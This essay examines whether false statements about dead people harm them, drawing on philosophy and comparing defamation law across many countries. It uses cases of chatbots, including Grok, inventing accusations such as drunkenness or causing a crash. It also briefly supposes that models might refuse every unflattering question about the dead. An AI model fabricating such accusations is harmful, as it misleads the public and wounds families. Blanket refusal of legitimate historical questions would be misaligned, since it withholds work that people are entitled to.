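The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to us, because good and bad consist in what a person feels and the dead feel nothing. He added that death comes only when we no longer exist. He was writing about the fear of death, but his argument applies even more easily to falsehoods. The captain had been dead for thirty years when the chatbot accused her, and nobody had accused her of anything while she was alive, so she and the injury never existed at the same time. Many philosophers reply to Epicurus that death is bad because it deprives us of more life. That reply doesn't show that the captain was harmed, because the chatbot has not deprived her of anything she would otherwise have experienced.

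The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that something can harm us even if we never feel it. In a 1974 essay, he imagined someone spreading a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. He thought the libel would clearly injure him even if he never found out about it. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, the things in which they have a stake, and argued that some of these can be set back after death. On this view, the captain had a stake in being known as a careful pilot, just as she had a stake in her daughter's future, and neither stake depended on her being there to feel pleased about it.

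That still leaves the problem of timing, which George Pitcher addressed in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984). "The dead captain" can mean her remains, which nobody can harm, or the living woman of 1990, whom we can still think and talk about. Pitcher held that the lie harms the living woman. The lie makes it true of her in 1990 that she would lose her good name, without changing anything that happened that year. Pitcher compared this with the case of Ronald Reagan, who was president at the time of writing. If the world blew up during the next president's term, it would already have been true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. Feinberg adopted this account and accepted its odd consequence that the captain was in a harmed state from the time she first cared about her reputation, although nobody could have known it.

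In "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981), Ernest Partridge had already objected to an earlier version of Feinberg's view. He argued that an interest has to matter to somebody, and that after death nothing matters to the person who had it. This is a strong objection to the idea that interests survive without an owner. It is weaker against Pitcher, because on his account the captain is alive when she has the interest. An Epicurean can still ask what difference the lie makes to her life, since every flight she made and every conversation she had is the same with or without it.

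Partridge still saw limits on what people may say about the dead. Living people care about what will happen to their names, and they benefit from a community that keeps faith with the dead, because each of them can then expect the same treatment. A lie about the captain would therefore wrong the living, especially today's pilots, who have good reason to want a world in which a manufacturer can't safely blame them for a broken cable once they are dead.

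Joan Callahan's "On Harming the Dead" (1987) tries to explain away the feeling that the captain has been harmed. Callahan argued that we picture dead people as they were in life and react on their behalf, and that any moral reason we have to act, as when we honour a will, comes from living people or from other values at stake. To test this, suppose that the captain's relatives and friends are gone and nobody alive remembers her. The lie about drink still seems unfair. The lie's falsity alone doesn't explain this. If the chatbot had instead said that she heroically steered the falling aircraft away from a school, when there was no school nearby, it would have misled the public just as much, but that lie hardly seems unfair to her. So our objection to the first lie must have something to do with the captain herself. Callahan can answer that this too is sympathy for an imagined living woman,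 and the example can't rule that out.

James Stacey Taylor goes further in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), defending the full Epicurean conclusion that events after death can neither harm nor wrong the person who died. Much then depends on whether Feinberg's example of a secret libel is convincing. A sceptic can argue that libelling a living person is bad because the libel may affect them, through a lost job or a colder greeting, and that we can't fully ignore this risk even when told the libel stays secret. The dead captain faces no such risk. People who aren't sure that a perfectly secret libel harms a living person have little reason to accept the rest of Feinberg's argument, but those who are sure will struggle to explain why death should make a difference.

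Immanuel Kant defended the dead without relying on interests. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he treated a good name as an innate possession. Because it isn't physical, a person doesn't lose it at death the way they lose ownership of a house. He wrote that someone who spreads a lie about him a century from now already injures him today. Kant thought that in questions of right we must set aside whether the person still exists in time, so his argument didn't assume an afterlife. On this view, the captain would have a claim even if she had no family and had never cared what anyone thought of her. But the argument assumes that a person can hold rights without existing at the time, which an Epicurean denies.

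Don Herzog, a legal and political theorist at the University of Michigan, makes a more down-to-earth case in *Defaming the Dead* (2017). He uses the term "oblivion thesis" for the view that the dead cannot be injured because they experience nothing, and he points out that the law is often inconsistent with it. For instance, courts enforce wills, and abusing a corpse is a wrong that seems to involve more than the distress of relatives.

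The inconsistency is clearer if the captain in the crash story survives for a week in a coma. A newspaper that calls her a drunk on the sixth day defames her, even though she will never know. If it prints the same words on the eighth day, the day after her death, common law gives nobody a claim for the damage to her name. Callahan's explanation of wills could also cover corpses, since courts may protect both for the sake of the living. It works less well for the coma, because the same living people would read the same words on either day. To explain the difference, an Epicurean would have to say that the captain might have woken up, which is true of only some comas.

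None of these arguments settles whether the captain has a claim of her own. Partridge's and Callahan's views allow us to condemn the lie even if she has none, so the disagreement is largely about whom the lie wrongs. That affects who should be able to complain.

### The public record and the right to complain

False blame can hide the real cause of a disaster and endanger people who never knew the first victims. If everyone believes that the captain was drunk, nobody has a reason to inspect the cables on other aircraft. At Hillsborough, the story about drunken fans drew attention away from the policing and the state of the ground. Byrne warned that content such as the Grok posts could undermine efforts to maintain public understanding of the disaster. AI output may also make a false record harder to correct. If users share a false reply widely, it could end up in the training data of later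 models, although nobody knows how often that happens with claims about the dead.

Damage to the public record can't fully explain what is wrong with these falsehoods. If it did, the invented story about the school would be as serious as the accusation of drunkenness. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with falsehoods about private life, since nobody outside one family in China needs to know what happened to a scarf on a windy day.

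The choice of victim has practical consequences:

| Whom the falsehood harms | Who could complain | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives, friends and survivors | Each of them, about their own distress or reputation | That person's lifetime |
| The dead person | An executor, a relative or someone the person chose; on Kant's view, anyone | No natural end, so lawmakers would have to pick one |
| The public | Anyone with evidence of the error, or a public body | As long as the falsehood circulates |

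If the captain's daughter was ten in 1996, she could complain about her own distress into the 2070s. If a captain had no family or close friends, nobody could complain on that basis, however damaging the lie. If the claim belongs to the captain, she could have left it to a colleague or a pilots' union in her will. If the public is the victim, an air accident investigator who never knew her could ask for a correction, but would have no obvious reason to receive money.

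A relative's distress can't be enough on its own to justify a complaint. If the captain really had been drunk, her daughter might be just as upset to read about it, and the public would still need to know. A right to complain about falsehoods therefore has to depend on evidence of what happened. Relatives can also disagree about what they want, as the respondents did about whether newspapers should mention suicide, so someone has to decide whose wishes count when one relative wants a detailed public correction and another wants silence.

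Time limits raise a similar difficulty. James Cameron's film *Titanic* (1997) shows the ship's first officer, William Murdoch, shooting passengers and then himself. Some witnesses had described an officer's suicide, but nobody established who it was. Murdoch's nephew objected, as did people in his home town of Dalbeattie in Scotland. In 1998, 86 years after Murdoch's death, the studio sent an executive there to apologise and to give £5,000 for a school prize in his name. A right limited to spouses and children would have excluded both the nephew and the town, and extending it to other relatives would still have excluded the town.

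## Why can the dead not be libelled in common-law countries?

In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, a defamation claim belongs only to the person whose reputation suffered, so nobody can bring one for the dead. Reformers have proposed exceptions since at least the 1970s, but lawmakers have nearly always refused, mainly because they worry about the effect on journalism and the writing of history. Their reasons are weaker when a machine has invented the accusation, but they still have some force.

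### Existing claims and later statements

Suppose a survivor of a stadium crush sues an AI company in London because its chatbot told users that he caused the deaths. His claim ends if he dies before the trial. If the chatbot repeats the accusation after his death, his daughter can't sue over it unless the words also damage her own reputation. Separate rules govern claims that already exist when someone dies and statements made after the death, and a country can change either rule without changing the other.

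In England, judges made the rule about statements made after a person's death, and Parliament has never altered it. The rule about claims that existed before death remains from a time when most personal claims died with the claimant. The *Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934* passed those claims to the estate, with exceptions for defamation, seduction, adultery and enticing away a spouse. Much of that list remains in New South Wales' *Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1944*, but England has since abolished the other three claims, so defamation is the only exception left there.

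American lawyers usually cite section 560 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute that courts rely on, although it isn't legislation. Under the section, which the court quoted in *Drake v. Park Newspapers of Northeastern Oklahoma, Inc*, a person who publishes defamatory matter about a dead person is not liable to the estate, descendants or relatives. In *Saari v. Gillett Communications of Atlanta, Inc* (1990), a man had burned to death in his car and a broadcaster had called his death "drug-related". His estate sued, alleging that this was false, but the Georgia Court of Appeals cited section 560 and held that there was no claim.

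In the United States, state survival statutes decide whether a libel claim that a person had while alive continues after their death. In Ohio it ends when the claimant dies, according to Minc Law's *Can You Defame & Slander a Dead Person?* New Jersey's highest court decided in 1984 that an estate could continue such a claim. In *Jeanine Adams Gruschus and June Adams Soelberg v. Curtis Publishing Company* (1965), a federal court noted that New Mexico's statute listed the claims that survived and did not mention libel. The court rejected two daughters' claim over an article about their father because they had no rights in his reputation.

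Australia's states and territories adopted near-identical defamation Acts from 2005, and section 10 rules out claims over statements about a dead person, whether they were published before or after the death. Only Tasmania left the section out. *Defamation and the Dead* (Potter, 2014), a briefing paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, suggests that this may leave room for claims there. That seems doubtful for statements made after a death, because leaving out a ban doesn't create a claim that the common law never recognised.

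The Canadian provinces outside Quebec also follow the common law. *Parties*, a chapter of McConchie and Potts's textbook on Canadian libel, explains that under the common law a person had to start and finish a defamation case while alive. Ontario's *Trustee Act* (1990) lets executors sue over other wrongs to the dead person, "except in cases of libel and slander".

Ireland has changed one of the two rules. Its *Civil Liability Act, 1961* excluded defamation from the claims that pass to an estate. Since the Defamation Act 2009, an estate can pursue a claim the person had before death, but it can recover only proven financial loss. In Scotland, an executor can generally continue a defamation case the person had already started. Neither country allows a claim over a statement made after the death.

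### Criminal libel and the American exceptions

Libelling a dead person could once be a crime in England because it might provoke the family to violence and so threaten public order. In *R v Topham* (1791), a jury convicted a newspaper proprietor over an attack on the late Earl Cowper. The judges set the conviction aside because the indictment did not allege that the proprietor meant to bring the family into contempt or provoke a breach of the peace. Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, warned that a general ban on discussing the conduct of the dead would exclude the most useful part of history.

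*R v Ensor* (1887) confirmed that little of the offence was left. Thomas Ensor had written a mock epitaph for the Cardiff politician John Batchelor, calling him a traitor to the Crown who was mourned by his unpaid creditors. The prosecution failed. The judge, Sir James Fitzjames Stephen, said the dead "have no rights and can suffer no wrongs", and that libel law does not protect the living from everything that gives them pain. Parliament abolished criminal libel in England, Wales and Northern Ireland through the Coroners and Justice Act 2009.

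Several American states wrote the old offence into their statutes, often with the phrase "blacken the memory of the dead". In 2014, Potter found such provisions in the criminal codes of Georgia, Idaho and Nevada. Georgia already had its provision when the estate of the man in the burning car sued, but it did not help the estate's case.

Texas uses similar words in the definition of libel that governs its civil cases. *Can a Writer Be Sued for Libeling the Dead?* (2017), a blog post, mentions Texas and Utah among the states with such definitions. But in *Renfro Drug Co. v. Lawson* (1942) the Texas Supreme Court held that the wording gave relatives no right to sue. The phrase is still in the statute, so a reader who finds it there could easily assume that it lets relatives sue.

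Rhode Island has a very narrow exception. Rhode Island General Laws' *Liability for damages for libel of a deceased person* (1974) allows a claim over "an obituary or similar account" in a newspaper or on a radio or television station, within three months of the death. The executor or administrator sues. Rhode Island's section on who benefits divides the money equally between the widow or husband and the children. Courts seem to have rarely interpreted the law. Under its wording, a newspaper that printed a false AI-written obituary could be liable, but a company whose chatbot gave the same text to a user probably could not, because a chatbot is neither a newspaper nor a broadcaster.

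### The Watson campaign and other attempts at reform

Most reform proposals have been modest. In 1975 a British committee chaired by the judge Neville Faulks recommended that close relatives be allowed to seek a declaration or an injunction, but not damages, for five years after a death. Ireland's Law Reform Commission made a similar proposal in 1991, with a three-year limit. Only the dead person's representative could have sued, after consulting the immediate family. In 1994 the Uniform Law Conference of Canada recommended a three-year right for relatives, but nobody acted on it, according to The Journalism Doctor's *Dead reckoning*.

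The longest campaign began in Glasgow in 1991, when another girl stabbed 16-year-old Diane Watson to death at her school. Diane's mother, Margaret, said in a statement to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press that the killer had threatened Diane beforehand and lain in wait with a large kitchen knife, and that the press coverage made the family's grief worse (Discover Leveson, 2011). According to The Independent's *Dead may sue for libel in Scotland*, Diane's brother Alan later took his own life at 16 after reading an article that alleged she had been a bully.

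Margaret and James Watson petitioned the Scottish Parliament in 2002 to prevent the defamation of murder victims and to stop convicted murderers from selling accounts of their crimes. They wrote that they had "no wish to profit" from a case, in material that the media-law blog Inforrm (2010) published. They wanted a publisher who lost to print a front-page apology and pay the costs.

The Scottish Government responded in January 2011 with a consultation called *Death of a Good Name*. Its spokesman had already told reporters that the government was "a very, very long way away" from changing the law, as Press Gazette reported in *Scotland to consult on 'libelling the dead'* (2010). Only 23 people and organisations replied. Individuals and victims' groups wanted close relatives to be able to sue over a recent death, and everyone else opposed it.

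Ministers then waited for the Leveson Inquiry. Lord Justice Leveson called the Watsons' proposal interesting in 2012 but did not recommend it. He asked whether Winston Churchill's family could sue over a book, and pointed out that the change would not stop reporters from harassing the bereaved or publishing truthful but insensitive stories. In 2013 the Scottish culture secretary, Fiona Hyslop, said there was no consensus for legislation. Her government asked for a line about respect for the recently dead in the new charter on press regulation, but the final charter did not include it.

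Members of the Westminster Parliament also tried to change the law. During debates on the Defamation Bill in 2012, the Liverpool MP Steve Rotheram asked what it would do for the parents of Georgia Varley, a teenager whose online memorial page had attracted abuse. The minister offered little comfort. Another Labour MP, Helen Goodman, proposed letting close relatives sue over statements made within a year of a death, but lost the vote. Lord Hunt withdrew a similar amendment with no time limit. Hansard's *Defamation Bill* (2012) records that one peer in the Lords debate conceded it would be "impossible to make" the scheme work but thought Parliament still owed families like the Watsons some form of redress.

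In 2017 the Scottish Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, reconsidered whether to allow claims for defaming the dead. Of the 18 people and organisations that answered this question, 16 opposed such claims. The Commission agreed, chiefly because it feared they would harm investigative journalism and research. It also saw no easy way to decide who could sue and for how long, and it did not want people to come to Scotland to bring claims they could not bring in England. Scotland rewrote much of its defamation law in 2021 without adding a claim for the dead.

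There seems to have been no new proposal of this kind in 2025 or 2026, although some places have updated their defamation laws for the internet. Saskatchewan replaced its 1909 Act on 1 October 2026. *Updated defamation law takes effect in Saskatchewan* (So, 2026) reports that the province's courts can now order third parties to take down or de-index harmful material, but it describes no changes concerning the dead.

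British and Irish politicians repeatedly suggested a press regulator as the alternative to a lawsuit. An Irish advisory group argued in 2003 that an effective press council could largely do what the 1991 proposal was meant to do, and the British minister who opposed Goodman's amendment treated the issue as partly one for Leveson. The decision to leave the law alone therefore relied partly on a substitute that doesn't help families with complaints about a chatbot, because press councils regulate only the publishers that have joined them.

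### Do the arguments for the rule hold up?

The most principled argument is that reputation is personal, so only the person who has lost it should be able to sue. The Scottish Law Commission added that defamation law exists to protect the defamed person's feelings, and a dead person has none. That claim is hard to reconcile with other parts of its report. The Commission recommended allowing people to sue only if a statement has reached a third party, reasoning that the law's fundamental purpose is to protect reputation and that hurt feelings are not enough. It also wanted companies, which have no feelings, to keep their right to sue.

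A better version of the argument is that damages compensate an injured person, and when that person is dead the money goes to somebody else. This is a reason to refuse damages, as the Irish Law Reform Commission proposed, but it doesn't rule out a court declaring that the statement was false. Williams (2018), reviewing Don Herzog's *Defaming the Dead*, thought Herzog had failed to show that the law rejects the view that the dead are beyond injury, but that he needed only the milder claim that this view shouldn't end the debate. The argument applies equally to a chatbot's statements because it doesn't depend on who the speaker is.

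Opponents also say that the dead cannot testify. Alan Cochrane, then the Scottish editor of The Telegraph, told a Scottish parliamentary committee that "the principal witness is dead". This is a serious difficulty if the accusation concerns a private conversation forty years ago, but much less of one if it concerns a disaster, where investigators may have collected statements, photographs and medical evidence. The Hillsborough jury reached its findings without hearing from any of the people who died. Scottish courts have also let relatives continue an appeal against a murder conviction after the convicted person's death, though the Commission saw that as different because the conviction was already public.

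A newspaper that accuses a dead person can be asked for its source, and the person, if alive, might have been able to explain why the source was wrong. If an AI model has invented the accusation, there is no source to rebut. An AI company sued in England would have to prove the accusation true, so it would need to find evidence afterwards. In America the family would usually have to prove it false, which could be hard if the person was obscure. Models are more likely to invent facts about people who left few records, and the lack of records also makes those inventions harder to disprove.

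The British minister Jonathan Djanogly argued in 2012 that if relatives could sue, publishers would have to be free to defend themselves by proving the allegations, and the family would have to sit through an argument about the dead person's character. That gives some families a good reason not to sue, but it is a weak argument for stopping the others, since a living claimant takes the same risk.

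The strongest argument for the rule is that allowing libel claims over the dead would hinder the writing of history. Lord Kenyon made this argument in 1791, and respondents to the Scottish Law Commission made it using the example of the television presenter Jimmy Savile. Savile died in October 2011, and reporting after his death revealed that he had sexually abused many people. *Legal Cases on Posthumous Reputation and Posthumous Privacy* (2024) uses cases from around the world to argue that laws protecting the dead can provide legal cover for censoring history.

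Reformers usually answer that a short time limit would protect historians, which would deal with Leveson's question about Churchill, who died in 1965. But it would not have helped the journalists who investigated Savile. ITV broadcast its exposé in October 2012, just under a year after he died, so even Goodman's one-year right could have covered it. ITV would have had a strong defence of truth, but a broadcaster has to consider the cost of a trial before it knows who will win. Index on Censorship (2010), a free-speech organisation, also objected that libel cases are so expensive that a new right would mainly help the wealthy protect their names after death. Djanogly thought publishers might wait until the one-year limit had passed.

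The rule also protects bad history. Charles Higham's biography of Errol Flynn accused the actor of having been a Nazi spy, a claim other biographers have disputed. Flynn's daughters sued and lost because the accusation was about him, not them. Defenders of the rule can accept this result, because a historian who fears a lawsuit over every mistake will also leave out things that are true.

That defence is weaker when a chatbot makes a claim with no source. Higham at least made an argument that other writers could check and attack. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a crash victim has done no research, and historians lose nothing if the developer has to withdraw the claim. But a company that faced possible lawsuits over millions of dead people might make its model refuse every unflattering question about them, including questions about Savile.

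Lawmakers could reduce this danger by limiting any new right to statements for which the company can produce no source, and by offering a correction instead of damages. But the first limit would exclude some of the worst cases, such as Grok's accusation against Liverpool fans, which has a source in the old police story. To cover such cases, a court would also have to ask whether a competent inquiry had already rejected the claim. Protecting posts that repeat rejected claims does little for historical debate.

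## Which legal systems protect the memory of the dead?

Germany, France, Poland, Japan, China and many other countries allow legal action over falsehoods about the dead. Many of their laws punish only people who meant to lie or to hurt a family, and usually nobody meant to do either when a chatbot gives a false answer. Relatives therefore have a better chance where they can bring a civil claim that doesn't depend on intent, as in Germany, Poland and Portugal.

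Suppose a coach runs off a mountain road and twelve people die, including a passenger named Anna Keller. Investigators conclude that the brakes failed. Five years later, when people ask a chatbot ordinary questions about the crash, it says that Keller caused it by grabbing the steering wheel. Her husband and daughter want the company behind the chatbot to stop this.

### Human dignity in Germany

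German law protects a person's dignity or good name after death through a post-mortem personality right, which relatives enforce on the dead person's behalf. Its modern form comes from a dispute over Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* (1936), about an actor who makes a career under the Nazis. Mann based the character on his former brother-in-law, Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son persuaded the courts to ban a West German edition, and in 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court left the ban in place on a tied vote. The judges held that the right to develop one's personality ends at death, but that the state must still protect a dead person's human dignity.

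The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's Constitutional Court, restated these rules in *1 BvR 19/22* (2022), a case about the former chancellor Helmut Kohl. Kohl had recorded long and often blunt conversations with a journalist who was ghostwriting his memoirs. The two fell out, and in 2014 the journalist published a book of quotations from the tapes. Kohl sued over 116 passages. He died in June 2017, while the case was on appeal, and his widow continued it. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that the publisher could print accurate quotations even where Kohl had asked on tape to keep them out of the memoirs. German law protects the dead against degradation and gross distortion of their lives, but not against indiscretion. A false statement is unlawful only if it strikes at the core of the person's claim to respect. The Constitutional Court declined to take up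 the widow's complaint.

German courts set a high threshold for finding that a publication violates a dead person's dignity because they can't weigh human dignity against free speech, although they do weigh a living person's reputation against it. Once a court finds a violation, free speech can't justify the publication, so judges want careful reasons before they make that finding.

In Germany, relatives can usually get an order to stop the publication, but not money. Helmut Kohl demanded €5 million and won €1 million in April 2017, two months before he died. The appeal court then dismissed the claim. The Federal Court of Justice had already held that such claims don't pass to heirs (Bundesgerichtshof, 2014). The Constitutional Court later accepted the reasoning that this kind of payment mainly gives satisfaction to the injured person, which a dead person can't receive (Bundesverfassungsgericht,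 *1 BvR 110/22*, 2022). Kohl's widow objected that the right becomes worthless if an old claimant is unlikely to outlive the lawsuit. The judges replied that orders to stop publication gave enough protection.

One important exception covers commercial use. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the daughter of Marlene Dietrich after a producer had licensed the actress's name and picture for products including a car. The court held that the commercial value of a personality passes to the heirs, who can claim damages if somebody exploits it. It later limited this protection to ten years after death. The exception wouldn't help Keller's family, because nobody is using her name to sell anything.

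Close relatives and people whom the dead person chose can enforce the dignity right, but strangers can't, as the VG Regensburg's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Verhüllung einer Gedenktafel für Dietrich Bonhoeffer* (2021) shows. The applicant wanted a concentration camp memorial to cover a plaque to Bonhoeffer, a theologian whom the Nazis killed, but had no right to speak for him.

The right has no fixed end but fades as public memory of the person fades. The Federal Court of Justice still protected the painter Emil Nolde more than thirty years after his death. This rule favours the famous, and Keller's protection might fade quickly because few people outside her family remember her. But the accusation that she killed eleven people may be the only thing most users ever read about her, which is a good argument that it grossly distorts her life. To get an order against the company, her husband wouldn't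 have to show that anyone there was at fault.

Disparaging the memory of a dead person is also a crime in Germany, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine, according to BMJ's *§ 189 StGB*, the justice ministry's text of section 189 of the Criminal Code. Lewik's *Request to prosecute, section 194 German Criminal Code* explains that relatives normally have to request a prosecution. They have three months from when they learn of the act and the offender. The offence requires intent and a serious attack, and German criminal law applies only to human beings, not to companies, so prosecutors would have to find an employee who at least accepted that the chatbot would make such a claim about Keller.

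### The feelings and honour of relatives

In France, Article 34 of the press law of 1881 allows prosecution for defaming a dead person's memory only if the author intended to harm the honour or reputation of a living heir, spouse or universal legatee (someone who inherits the whole estate). Proceedings must begin within three months of publication. A defendant convicted of defaming a private individual normally pays a fine of up to €12,000, and the court can also award damages.

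Under article 34, even someone who knowingly lies about Keller commits no offence unless the lie was also aimed at her family. The family cannot avoid this intent requirement by suing for ordinary negligence. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, ruled that out in 2000 in a case about a dead army officer whom a magazine had linked to torture in Algeria. Relatives do have a right of reply, whatever the author intended. This works well with a newspaper, which can print the reply for the same readers, but less well with a chatbot, which generates a new answer for each user.

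Poland has no special offence of this kind, but its courts treat a family's attachment to a dead relative's memory as one of the personal interests that the Civil Code protects. The claim belongs to the person who was close to the dead, and it does not expire at a fixed time after the death. The claimant must show that the statement violated this interest, and the defendant must then prove that it acted lawfully, usually by showing that the statement was true and that there was a legitimate reason to publish it. A court can order a correction or an apology without finding fault, but it usually requires fault before awarding money. Keller's daughter would have a better claim in Poland than almost anywhere else, provided the court held the company responsible for its chatbot's answers.

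Japan has a narrow criminal offence and a broader civil claim. Under article 230 of its Penal Code, defaming a dead person is a crime only if the statement is false, and most scholars think the offender must know it is false. Relatives or descendants must complain within six months of learning who the offender is, and the maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of ¥500,000. In civil cases, relatives can seek damages for injury to their own feelings of love and respect for the dead, and carelessness can be enough. The Tokyo High Court held in 1979 that these feelings weaken over time while the freedom to investigate history becomes more important. It rejected a claim by the nephew of a diplomat who had died more than forty years before a novelist wrote about him.

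Quebec has a civil code, unlike the other Canadian provinces, but it has no special rule for statements made after a death. Relatives must rely on the general duty in article 1457 not to injure others through fault, and prove that the words injured them personally. Carelessness can amount to fault, so a family could argue that a company ignored a known problem. But a judge might well decide that an accusation against Keller alone did not directly injure her daughter. A claimant must sue for defamation within one year of learning of the statement.

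### Criminal complaints by relatives

Elsewhere, the main protection is a criminal offence. The authorities prosecute it after relatives complain, or in some cases relatives prosecute it themselves. These laws differ most in how long they protect the dead and what the offender must have known.

| Country | Who may complain, and for how long | What the offender must have done | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
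| Italy | Close relatives, within three months of learning of it | Knowingly damaged the dead person's reputation; the law doesn't always require falsity | Three years if published |
| Switzerland | Relatives, within three months of learning who did it; none if the death was over 30 years earlier | Made a damaging accusation without proof or good reason to believe it, or knowingly lied | A fine, or three years for a knowing lie |
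| Portugal | Close relatives, within six months of learning of it; none more than 50 years after the death | Seriously and intentionally offended the dead person's memory | Six months, or somewhat more if published widely |
| South Korea | Relatives or descendants, within six months of learning who did it | Publicly stated a falsehood, aware that it was false | Two years |
| Taiwan | Spouse, direct descendants and some other relatives, within six months of learning who did it | Intentionally spread a defamatory claim; truth on a public matter is a defence | One year |
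| India | Family or near relatives, generally within three years | Intended the accusation to hurt their feelings | Two years |
| Philippines | Heirs or family in practice, within one year | Maliciously "blackened the memory" of the dead | About four years in print, eight online |

Most of these countries also allow a fine instead of prison. India replaced its colonial Penal Code in July 2024, but section 356 of the new code keeps the old rule on the dead almost word for word. The section gives families no civil claim. In civil cases India follows the common law, as the Media Legal Defence Initiative (2017) explained in a brief to the European Court of Human Rights. The Philippine wording came from an American-era libel statute and resembles a phrase still used in several US states.

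A Philippine court normally presumes that a defamatory statement is malicious, and the defendant has to rebut that presumption. This helps relatives more than the other intent rules do, though prosecutors would still have to identify the person who published the words or caused their publication. The Swiss rule also helps, because an offender who honestly believed a false accusation needs a good reason for the belief, but an employee who had never heard of Keller neither made nor believed the accusation.

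Article 71 of Portugal's Civil Code extends a person's personality rights beyond death. A surviving spouse, descendants, ascendants, siblings, nephews, nieces or heirs can ask a court for suitable measures to prevent or reduce the harm. South Korea has a similar remedy for thirty years after a death, but it applies only to press reports, broadcast reports and internet news services, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot.

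### China's heroes and martyrs

China protects everyone's reputation after death, but protects some people much more than others. Article 994 of the Civil Code allows a dead person's spouse, children and parents to sue over harm to the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If none of them is alive, siblings, grandparents and grandchildren can sue instead. The right has no fixed time limit after the death and ends in practice when no close relatives are left. A court can order the defendant to stop, apologise and restore the person's reputation. To get damages, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant was at least careless.

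Article 185 of China's Civil Code imposes civil liability on anyone who harms the reputation of "heroes and martyrs" and thereby damages the public interest. If the dead person has no close relatives, or the relatives don't sue, a 2018 law lets public prosecutors bring the case. Since March 2021 it has also been a crime to insult or slander heroes and martyrs in serious circumstances, with a maximum sentence of three years. The protection has no end date, because the state can sue even when nobody who knew the dead person is still alive.

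If officials had declared Keller a martyr for rescuing other passengers, prosecutors could therefore sue even if her family didn't want them to. More often, though, the state has used these rules against people who questioned its account of history. In 2016 a Beijing court ordered the historian Hong Zhenkuai to apologise for articles questioning details of a famous story about five soldiers who jumped from a cliff in 1941 to avoid capture by the Japanese. The sons of two of the soldiers had sued him. In 2021 another court jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months after he doubted the official number of Chinese soldiers killed in a border clash with India. The former journalist Luo Changping received a seven-month sentence in 2022 for mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War.

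A law like this also gives AI companies a reason to make their models repeat the official version. That could spare some families a false accusation, but if officials had blamed the wrong person, it would just as effectively keep a true account of a disaster from the public.

### Historians in court

Laws that protect only families can also put historians at legal risk. Taiwan's best-known case began in 1976, when the writer Guo Shouhua suggested that the poet Han Yu, who died in 824, had ruined his health with sulphur-based medicine after catching a venereal disease. A man who traced his descent from Han Yu over 39 generations complained, and the court convicted and fined Guo. The law let direct descendants complain, however many generations removed.

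A more recent Polish case shows that even a civil claim for an apology can put pressure on researchers. *Night Without End* (2018), a study of Jews in occupied Poland edited by Barbara Engelking and Jan Grabowski, drew on a survivor's testimony to link a wartime village head to the deaths of Jews. His elderly niece sued with the support of a campaign group that defends Poland's reputation. In February 2021 a Warsaw court ordered the two historians to apologise but refused to award damages. An appeal court overturned the judgment six months later, but other researchers would have been watching the case closely.

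In Japan, a former army commander and the brother of another commander sued the novelist Kenzaburo Oe in 2005 over his account of military involvement in mass suicides on Okinawa in 1945. They lost at every level, but the case lasted until 2011.

The Media Legal Defence Initiative, which helps journalists fight lawsuits, argues that the possibility of cases for defaming the dead is enough to deter reporting. But in South Korea the offence has also protected a dead witness's reputation against a powerful man. The former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan wrote in a 2017 memoir that a dead priest had lied about seeing helicopters fire on people in Gwangju in 1980. In 2020 a court found that the shooting had happened and gave Chun a suspended prison sentence for defaming the priest. Chun died in 2021, before his appeal ended.

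Short time limits would have prevented the Han Yu case and the Polish case, but not the prosecution of Qiu, whose posts concerned soldiers who had died the year before. Allowing claims only over unsourced statements would have protected Engelking and Grabowski, who could cite testimony that others could examine.

### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights sets outer limits on these national laws. It hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, so relatives can bring a case against a government whose courts failed them, but not directly against an AI company. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, and article 10 protects freedom of expression. The main uncertainty is whether article 8 protects the dead themselves or only their relatives.

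In *Putistin v. Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights first clearly accepted that a dead relative's reputation can, in certain circumstances, affect a living person's private life and identity. The applicant's father, Mikhail Putistin, had played in the so-called Death Match of 1942, when a team made up mostly of professional footballers working at a Kyiv bakery beat a German military side 5–3. The Germans later shot four of the players. In 2001 a newspaper quoted a film producer who said that the other players had worked for the police and collaborated with the Gestapo. Putistin's son had archive documents showing that his father had been held in a concentration camp. He lost the case because the article didn't name his father, whose name appeared only on a reproduced match poster in print too small to read, so the effect on the son was remote.

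Keller's family would be in a stronger position on that point, since the chatbot names her. She is also a private person, which mattered in *Dzhugashvili v. Russia* (2014). Stalin's grandson had sued the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* and the writer of an article that called Stalin a "bloodthirsty cannibal", seeking 10 million roubles. The article was about the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyń. Russian law at the time let any "persons concerned" seek protection for a dead person's honour, but the Russian courts rejected the claim. The European Court of Human Rights then dismissed the grandson's complaint. It held that he couldn't exercise Stalin's article 8 rights, because such rights aren't transferable, and that the reputations of private families deserve more protection than those of leaders whose conduct is a matter of history.

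*Genner v. Austria* (2016) made the position less clear. The day after an Austrian interior minister died unexpectedly, Michael Genner, who worked for a refugee charity, published a statement welcoming her death and comparing her to Nazi officials who organised crimes from their desks. Her husband brought a private prosecution, and the court fined Genner €1,200, half of it suspended. The Strasbourg judges upheld the fine. They stressed the timing and the lack of evidence for the accusations, and described an insult on the day after a death as an attack on "the core of personality rights". They also said the fine protected the minister's own reputation as well as her family's. David (2016), in *Insulting a politician right after her death*, thought this cast doubt on the rule in the Stalin case, because the judges appeared to protect the dead minister herself.

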